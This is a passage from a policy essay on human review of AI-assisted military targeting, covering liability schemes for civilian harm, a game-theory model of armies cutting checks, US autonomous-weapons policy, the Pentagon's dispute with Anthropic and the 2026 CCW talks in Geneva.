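Reviewers could also record why they approved each target. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets per shift, writing each reason for one minute would take 16 hours and 40 minutes of staff time, or about 7 per cent of the total. Reviewers might paste the same sentence every time, but an investigator who found 50 identical reasons entered 20 seconds apart would have evidence that the review was cursory.

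If the records name only the analysts who approved strikes, they will help create the crumple zone that Elish describes. The records should also show who lowered the threshold, who set the number of targets and who removed a check, since these decisions can affect thousands of strikes.

Military investigators have access to the records of a strike but work for the organisation under investigation. The UN mission on Iran was independent of the American military and could examine the effects of the Minab strike, but it could not order the Pentagon to open its files. A better arrangement would let outside investigators with security clearance see the full record and publish a summary without sensitive details. The deadline should run from the date of the strike, so that the military cannot postpone it by prolonging its own inquiry.

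### Crootof's proposal that states pay without proof of fault

Crootof proposes treating serious violations of the law of war as "war torts" for which states must pay, alongside war crimes for which individuals go to prison. Tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people compensate those they injure, changed greatly during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure many people whom nobody had meant to hurt. She argues for strict liability for autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove anyone was at fault.

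Crootof's original proposal covered violations of the law. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, extends it to lawful acts that harm civilians, which is a much bigger change. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) explains that states currently owe civilians nothing for lawful harm, and that victims of unlawful harm often receive nothing either. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* (Smart) examines the "combat exclusion" in the American compensation scheme.

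Voluntary payments vary widely. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655, an average of about $249,000 per victim. After Kunduz, it offered $6,000 for each person killed, which would have totaled $252,000 for all 42 dead. Iran had taken its case to the International Court of Justice, an option with no equivalent for the families in Kunduz.

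Under strict liability, a claimant would have to prove the harm and whose weapon caused it, but not why the software chose the target, so no one would need to examine the model to decide the claim. A state could also use its payments to judge whether an extra check is worth the cost. Suppose it pays $250,000 for each civilian death, and ten of its 1,000 strikes hit the wrong building and kill four civilians each. It would owe $10 million. An extra check that cost $1 million and caught half of those mistakes would reduce the payments by $5 million.

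The same figures show that the incentive is weak. Four deaths would cost $1 million, less than the price of a single Tomahawk missile. A rich government might treat the payments as a minor running cost. It might also deny carrying out a strike, since the attacker's identity would be almost the only thing left to dispute. One answer would be to presume that a strike came from whichever side had aircraft or missiles in the area, unless that side released records showing otherwise.

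Paying for lawful harm also raises a question of fairness between states. Ukraine, for example, would owe money for civilians killed in its lawful strikes on the forces invading it. Smart considers the case for payment strongest when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict, but states rarely agree on who started a conflict.

The largest obstacle is getting states to join. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) cites environmental law, in which governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for damage but brought few into force. Crootof observes that states instead create separate institutions for particular crises, such as a proposed claims commission for Ukraine. Such institutions can help many people, but only those whose cause is popular enough.

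Under her scheme, families in Minab could claim compensation without waiting for the Pentagon's report, because the early findings already attribute the missiles to American forces. They would still need the report to learn why planners chose the school.

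## Rules on human control, and the competition that works against them

Rules on human control are meant to prevent mistaken strikes. Most governments accept the need for such control, but several of those building the most advanced weapons do not want a treaty that might slow them down. One reason is that they fear a faster enemy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg News report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon warns in the doctrine that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

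### Why two armies might both cut their checks

A simple game shows how this fear could lead both sides to check less. Suppose two armies at war each choose between a full review of targets and a short one. An army makes 10 wrong strikes with the full review and 30 with the short one. It loses one point for each wrong strike it makes, in wasted weapons and lost support. An army that reviews faster than its enemy gains 30 points by striking first, and the enemy loses 30. If both review at the same speed, neither gains.

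| | Army B keeps the full review | Army B cuts its review |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps the full review** | A −10, B −10; 20 wrong strikes in all | A −40, B 0; 40 wrong strikes |
| **Army A cuts its review** | A 0, B −40; 40 wrong strikes | A −30, B −30; 60 wrong strikes |

Whatever B does, A scores 10 points higher by cutting its review, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut their reviews and score −30 instead of −10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The deaths of people killed by mistake affect the scores only to the extent that they hurt the army that killed them.

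The result depends on the invented numbers. Here an army that cuts its review gains 30 points of advantage and makes 20 more wrong strikes. If it lost two points for each wrong strike, it would do better to keep the full review whatever the enemy did. The same would be true if speed were worth less than 20 points.

A ship under missile attack has to respond quickly, but speed mattered little at Minab, where the building had stood for years. The game is also a poor fit for the two best-documented cases of targeting software. Hamas was not racing Israel to process targets, and the officers in Gaza described pressure from their own commanders. Rivalry with China may have encouraged the Pentagon to build Maven, but it does not explain why nobody looked at a recent picture of the school in Iran. In Ukraine, jamming gives autonomous drones an advantage by cutting the radio link, which is a different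 problem from a pilot deciding too slowly.

Checking may take up little of the time spent on a target. If analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, as Drew Cukor estimated, dropping the analysis would have saved very little. But if software cuts the time needed to gather data on one target from 58 minutes to one, two minutes of analysis become two-thirds of the total and the obvious thing to cut.

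Even then, a shorter check may hardly speed up a single attack. If a missile takes an hour to arrive, skipping a ten-minute check reduces the total from 70 minutes to 60. The gain is larger for a long list of targets, because the number of reviewers limits how many an army can strike in a day.

Mistakes also harm the attacker. A missile that hits a school does no damage to the enemy's navy, and the Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. In Afghanistan, American forces reduced civilian harm with no apparent loss of effectiveness, so taking more care does not always make an army less effective. But civilians suffer most of the harm, and an army can ignore much of it by not counting the casualties. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises British plans for autonomous targeting, citing concerns about human control and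 the danger to civilians. He also faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such a record, the ministry would find it hard to tell whether faster targeting had made its strikes less accurate.

Restraint is also difficult to verify. Inspectors who can count missiles still cannot see how long an analyst looked at a file. The only difference between a drone that needs a pilot to choose its target and one that does not may be software, which the owner can change overnight.

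Inspection would not help in a single round of the game, because an army scores more by cutting the review even against an enemy known to be careful. It helps if the armies face each other repeatedly. An army that cuts first gains 10 points a round until its enemy notices and does the same. From then on, it is 20 points a round worse off than if both had kept the full review. If the enemy notices after one round, the next round wipes out the gain. If the enemy takes five rounds to notice, the first army has gained 50 points and does not fall behind until the third round after that.

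States have sometimes agreed on limits early. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. But few armies can have expected blinding lasers to win a war, so they were easier to give up. Armies also have a legal duty to verify targets whether or not the enemy does, so competition may explain why they are tempted to cut their checks, but it does not legally excuse them for doing so.

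### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* adds that the use of these weapons must comply with the laws of war and applicable treaties.

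The directive neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a person to approve each strike. A commander who studies an empty stretch of sea for an hour before activating a weapon could satisfy it. The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide whether five minutes would also be enough.

Weapons must pass reviews of whether their design allows this judgment, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The 2023 directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts from this approval some weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if a person supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval for an urgent military need.

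The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable, but the waiver is more open to competitive pressure because a rival's progress can make almost any new weapon seem urgent. Software such as Maven mostly falls outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. AP reports that his memo called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but it had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the existing definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

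The April doctrine already envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them, which would put the person "on the loop". It calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone would create serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. It also contains new material on reducing civilian harm. The public cannot judge how this fits with what it says about AI, because the latest version available to them dates from 2018.

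A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be true of today's systems even if the doctrine is right about future ones, and it does not specify which decisions count as critical. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents that would turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, but he did not promise that the number of reviewers would grow with the number of options.

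### The Pentagon and Anthropic

According to AP, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Anthropic's model, Claude. Hegseth also tried to have the firm declared a supply chain risk, a label intended to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging systems that matter to national security. Anthropic sued.

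The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a military that depends on a supplier would not want to discover during a war that a contract forbids a lawful operation. But a company is normally free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and it may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. When Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, the government did not treat it as a saboteur. The Pentagon could have bought from another company when Anthropic refused, so the supply chain label seems hard to justify on the facts AP reports.

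A contract that allowed every lawful use would let the Pentagon decide how long reviews take, because the law of war sets no minimum review time.

Anthropic's condition would not have lengthened those reviews either. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. People formally decided on those strikes, so a clause about fully autonomous weapons would not have covered them. If one company refuses, that also has little effect when a competitor will supply the same thing, so AI companies are in a similar position to the two armies.

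### What Geneva agreed in September, and what it cut

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting the "elements of an instrument", a text that could become a treaty or remain a set of recommendations.

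GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It prohibits weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also states that human judgement and control are needed, and that states "should" take measures such as having a person assess the legal obligations and limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also try to prevent automation bias. They must have an effective way to investigate incidents, but the mechanism is internal, and nobody outside the state would check its findings.

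The experts adopted a final version by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
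| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Design and development | Covered along with use | References removed |
| Law that applies | International law, especially the law of war | Only the law of war |
| Ethical considerations | States should have regard for them | Reference removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | None of these words appears | References from a later draft removed |

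The last row shows that some of the wording the two powers removed had entered the text only during 2026. The references to explainability and traceability would still have been useful, because they concern whether anyone can find out why a weapon selected its target.

The Washington Post reported another cut, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to IANS's summary of the article, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Fakti's summary says the requirement covered only "certain" targets. An opinion column carried by Formosa Deportiva says the diplomats weakened the provision. None of these accounts quotes the provision.

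A review of every target would have been hard to fit into the draft. If a person must examine each target before the attack, the weapon no longer selects and engages targets without human intervention, so the draft's own characterisation would not cover it. A review of certain targets makes more sense. For example, a weapon might attack tanks by itself but need a person's approval to attack anything near a town.

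Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate still wanted the text to serve as the basis for negotiations, but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

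### A mandate to "elaborate"

In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to an article on allAfrica by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank.

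An earlier Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as its only opponents, so the United States and Israel have since moved into open opposition, though the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, whereas the 2024 one led to a meeting in New York.

A vote in New York also commits a government to less than a negotiating mandate in Geneva does. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but the treaty requires every party to agree.

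At the CCW's review conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference agreed on 21 November, after overnight talks, to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have. It could become a binding protocol or remain a political declaration.

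Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts' mandate has advanced from formulating elements to developing an instrument. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, and armies can field many new weapons before the end of 2028.

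Supporters of a treaty have practical reasons as well as moral ones. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law for itself. The ICRC says clear rules would save developers from expensive redesigns. Hassen argues that African civilians have already suffered from cluster munitions made elsewhere and could suffer from imported autonomous weapons too. She wants buyers to require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, thought one year of negotiations would be enough because much of the drafting was finished.

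Russia told the September meeting that international law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form this should take. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia is partly right about existing law, since attacking a petrol station that serves only civilians is unlawful whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But existing law requires only "feasible" checks, and states disagree about whether a person must make them. A treaty could settle that disagreement, but letting each state decide, as Russia proposes, would not.

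According to diplomats who spoke to The Guardian, Russia deliberately obstructed the November talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still did not want a binding treaty. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of The Guardian's article, reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, so the division did not follow the usual alliances. Britain had welcomed the September text and said the CCW was uniquely suited to the work, which is compatible with preferring a non-binding agreement.

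The RBC-Ukraine summary of the same article mentions an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal, saying states can conclude treaties in 15 months.

States that want to move faster could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. No single country could then block the text, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join. The treaty would then bind the armies that were already willing to be careful. It could still influence the others if it made autonomous attacks on civilians more damaging to their reputations, or if their allies refused to host or supply the weapons.

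### What each proposal would do to review time

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. In a summary of its working paper for the September talks (ICRC, 2026), it adds that the rest should attack only objects that are military by nature. It would also limit where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale armies could use them. After the November conference, the ICRC returned to the ban on anti-personnel weapons in a post on its blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

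| Proposal | Effect on checking by people | Effect on decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons | Removes weapons that no check before launch could make safe | None |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | A person must choose each human target, for however long they like | None directly; armies may use more of them |
| Allow only objects that are military by nature | Leaves less to check, because the target's current use matters less | None |
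| Limit area and duration | Makes a thorough check possible and keeps it recent | None |
| Limit the number of attacks | Gives each attack a larger share of the check before launch | None |
| Require supervision | Adds a check during the attack, if the link works and there is time | None, since a person already decides |

A treaty banning unpredictable weapons would have to define how much unpredictability is too much, because every weapon sometimes misses. It would need a test that armies could apply, such as a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong kind of object under realistic conditions. Without one, each state would probably judge its own weapons predictable enough.

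A ban on weapons that target people would forbid the "Terminator mode" reported from Ukraine's 2024 test. It would not have affected the Zaporizhzhia drone, if that drone was looking for propane tanks. The rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have affected it, because a petrol station is not such an object. That rule would also forbid an autonomous attack on a house occupied by troops. An army might reasonably object, though a person could still choose to attack the house.

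Limits on area can greatly reduce the time needed to check for civilians. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to search each square kilometre of recent images. A circle with a radius of five kilometres would take almost 20 hours, and the first images would be nearly a day old by the end. A circle with a radius of one kilometre would take about 47 minutes.

Duration matters in the same way. If civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one arrives is 8 per cent during a ten-minute mission and 95 per cent during a six-hour mission. A limit on the number of attacks works differently, by leaving more time to check each one. If staff spend two hours checking before they activate a weapon, that allows 30 minutes per attack for a weapon that may attack four times, but only three minutes for one that may attack 40 times.

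All these limits would slow an army down, but they would do so before launch, when there is usually more time. They would be much less suitable for missile defence, where a ship may need to fire many times in a few minutes. A treaty could therefore set looser limits for weapons that fire only at incoming missiles.

Supervision is the least dependable of the proposals. A person who needs 30 seconds to look at each target can handle two drones that each find a target in the same minute, but not ten. Jamming can also cut the supervisor's link to the drone. The December 2025 draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. A drone with no radio could meet that standard with a self-destruct timer, which would limit how long it searched but would not let anyone stop a particular attack.

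None of the proposals covers decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, so none would have lengthened the reviews in Gaza or at Minab. The column in Formosa Deportiva criticises the Geneva talks for this omission. A ban on weapons that target people could increase the use of such software. An army that could no longer let a drone choose its human targets might instead use the same program to list names for a person to approve.

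A rule for decision-support systems would have to specify what a reviewer must examine and how many targets one reviewer may approve. For example, a limit of 40 targets per reviewer in a 12-hour shift would allow an average of 18 minutes for each. A headquarters with 20 reviewers could then approve at most 800 targets per shift, however many the software proposed. Reviewers could still approve a target in 20 seconds, so the army would also need to log what they opened. Armies would probably keep the exact limit secret, since an enemy could learn from it how many targets they could handle. But any government could adopt such a rule for its own forces without waiting for 127 other countries to agree.
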